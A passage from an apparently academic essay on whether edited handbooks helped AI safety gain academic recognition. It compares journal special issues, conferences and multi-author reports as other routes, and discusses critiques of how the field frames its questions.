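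The introduction to Edward Elgar's handbook defines global governance and separates explaining it from judging it, which is at least an attempt to shape the chapters that follow. Yampolskiy's book puts its commissioned chapters in alphabetical order, and the editor of a book like that would probably find it harder to claim academic standing for the editing.

The panel treats co-editors fairly generously, assessing the editing as a whole for each one who made a significant contribution. Even so, universities seldom submit edited books. In 2021 these made up 5% of the work submitted in the arts and humanities, less than 1% in philosophy, and 30 of the 5,867 pieces in law.

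### Whether the field gained acceptance

Some signs of acceptance followed the books, as we would expect if they helped AI safety as a field. *International Affairs*, an established journal, reviewed the 2018 volume within about a year, and two academic journals reviewed the Oxford handbook. The later handbooks from Cambridge and Oxford covered safety briefly, but Edward Elgar's did not cover it.

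University posts and courses would be stronger evidence than reviews, because a university that creates a permanent post commits money for decades. The most useful record would list these posts and courses, their starting dates, and the books cited in the proposals for them.

Even if the book came first and the posts followed, that wouldn't show that the book caused them. Publishers bring out handbooks because they expect them to sell. One told the British Academy that its handbook series was "by far our most lucrative". Publishers will therefore look for subjects that are already growing, and a growing subject would get more reviews, posts and courses even without a handbook.

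Law schools were already treating AI as a serious subject before the Oxford handbook appeared. The law panel in REF 2021 noticed a growing number of submissions on the legal and ethical questions that AI raises. Universities had to choose from work published by the end of 2020, more than a year before the handbook's first chapter went online. However, the panel was describing AI law in general, and the loss of human control may have taken longer to become respectable as a research topic.

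AI safety itself also gained recognition after 2018, though no new volume in those years was mainly about it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Singapore AI Safety Institute, 2026) had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including academics from Oxford, Berkeley and Tsinghua and staff of government safety institutes in Britain, Japan and South Korea. Some of that recognition would surely have come without the 2018 volume, but the book may have helped a little in its first years, when academics who wanted to propose a course had few other books to point to.

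Publishers could release their records of handbook proposals to help show whether a handbook improves a subject's academic standing. If subjects whose handbooks they narrowly accepted later did better than subjects whose handbooks they narrowly rejected, the handbooks probably made a difference.

### Other routes in 2025 and 2026

In 2025 or 2026, someone who wanted academic recognition for work on AI safety had several alternatives to publishing in an edited volume. The times and prices below come from particular examples, so they are only a rough guide.

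| Route | Who reviews the work | Time | Price to readers | Who can contribute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edited volume | The editors, sometimes with outside reviewers | Often two years or more | Up to $220 for a hardback, though some are free | People the editors invite, or who answer a call |
| Journal special issue | Usually guest editors and outside reviewers | Under five months from call to deadline, then review | A subscription, unless someone pays to make the article free | Usually anyone |
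| Selective conference | Reviewers, before the event | About five months from deadline to event | Free in this example | Anyone |
| Multi-author report | Mainly its own contributors | About two months from meeting to publication | Free | Experts whom the organisers bring together |

A journal special issue is the closest substitute for an edited volume. On 8 January 2026, Dias (2026) posted a call in *CFP* for papers for a collection on AI agents in Springer's journal *AI and Ethics*, with a deadline of 31 May. The call was open to philosophers, engineers, lawyers, social scientists and people in AI safety, and one of the six guest editors was from Google Research.

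The British Academy found that editors with a set of papers often choose a journal if they want to publish quickly and a book if the papers are long. A special issue also goes to the journal's existing subscribers, whereas a book has to compete for library budgets, so book publishers have a reason to insist that the chapters fit together. A lawyer with a long argument about a law that won't change soon might reasonably choose the book.

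For most technical papers, a selective conference is better than an edited volume in nearly every way. The timetable in the table is from the 2012 European Conference on Artificial Intelligence, which took submissions in March, met in August and published its papers free online the same year. But a conference paper has to be short and report something new, so the format is poorly suited to a survey or a speculative essay.

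Unlike a printed handbook, a regularly updated report can add a new part a year later. The best known of these reports is the International AI Safety Report, which surveys the evidence on AI risks. The Singapore AI Safety Institute describes its own report as a complement that sets out research priorities. Participants met on 18 and 19 May 2026, and the Singapore report came out in July. The previous year's version had three main parts, on assessing risks, building safe systems and controlling them after release. The new one adds a fourth, on helping society withstand failures and misuse, because a growing number of incidents had shown that prevention wasn't enough.

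The report's contributors also include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Alibaba and Huawei. The handbooks included few such people, and hardly any of the Oxford handbook's authors worked for AI developers. The developers' involvement gives the report influence with governments and companies, but it also means that they helped set the priorities for research on their own products.

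Such a report is worth less to an individual academic. It names three lead writers, and a hiring committee can't tell what most of the other contributors wrote. British universities can submit reports for outside bodies to the REF, but these were only 291 of the 56,650 pieces of work that REF 2021 counted in the social sciences (about half a percent). An author who needs a job would usually do better with a chapter, because a chapter names its author.

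### Whether the field asks good questions

Some scholars who study AI safety critically object to how the field frames its main question, and getting more books and chapters accepted would not answer that objection. Publishers consider whether a book is competent and whether it will sell. Reviewers mostly judge a chapter by the standards of its own field, so they could approve every chapter in a handbook even if the question were badly framed.

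The University of Copenhagen's *1st Workshop on Critical AI Safety* (2026) lists 17 talks and three keynotes by people who map or criticise the field. Several talks are about its basic concepts. Alexandru Mateescu's is on how AI safety defines what it studies, and Mariana Lins Costa's is on "methodological anthropomorphism" in safety tests, meaning that researchers build human traits into how they study machines. Nina Rajcic's is called "Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder". Other speakers focus more on power. Eugene Kim presents AI safety as an instrument of "AI hegemony", and Meridian Monthy connects the AI safety community with "legitimacy infrastructure".

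Rajcic's title points to a problem especially for the 2018 volume, because many of its chapters are about the goals and values of AI systems. If a goal is only a description that an observer finds convenient, there may be no definite answer to which goals a future AI will have. A defender of those chapters could reply that the description is useful as long as it predicts what the system will do. For example, treating a thermostat as if it wanted the room at 20 degrees gives the right predictions, even though it doesn't want anything. Some work in the field, such as Kurakin and colleagues' experiment with printed images, doesn't depend on the idea that AI systems have goals.

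The concern about editors' power is harder to dismiss. An editor who chooses the contributors to a standard handbook also influences which risks students learn to take seriously, and the early volumes repeatedly drew on the same few writers. Critics could fairly say that a publisher's name made that group's priorities look more widely shared than they were. The usual remedy is to include critics as contributors, as *Singularity Hypotheses* did.

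A recent chapter in *Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, edited by Steven Gouveia, is more hopeful. It presents AI safety as an emerging "paradigm", the philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn's term for the problems, methods and standards that researchers in a mature field share. Its author argues that the alignment problem needs its own paradigm because solving it takes more than machine learning research normally aims for, including breakthroughs in ethics and projects on how the science itself should work.

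This is a large concession to the critics. If the paradigm is still emerging, researchers haven't yet agreed on what the problem is or what would count as solving it. Yampolskiy's contributors fit that description, since they disagreed about both the definition of safe AI and how soon it would matter. Kuhn thought textbooks present the results of a paradigm that researchers have already accepted. A handbook published earlier can describe the competing views, but its publisher can't decide between them.
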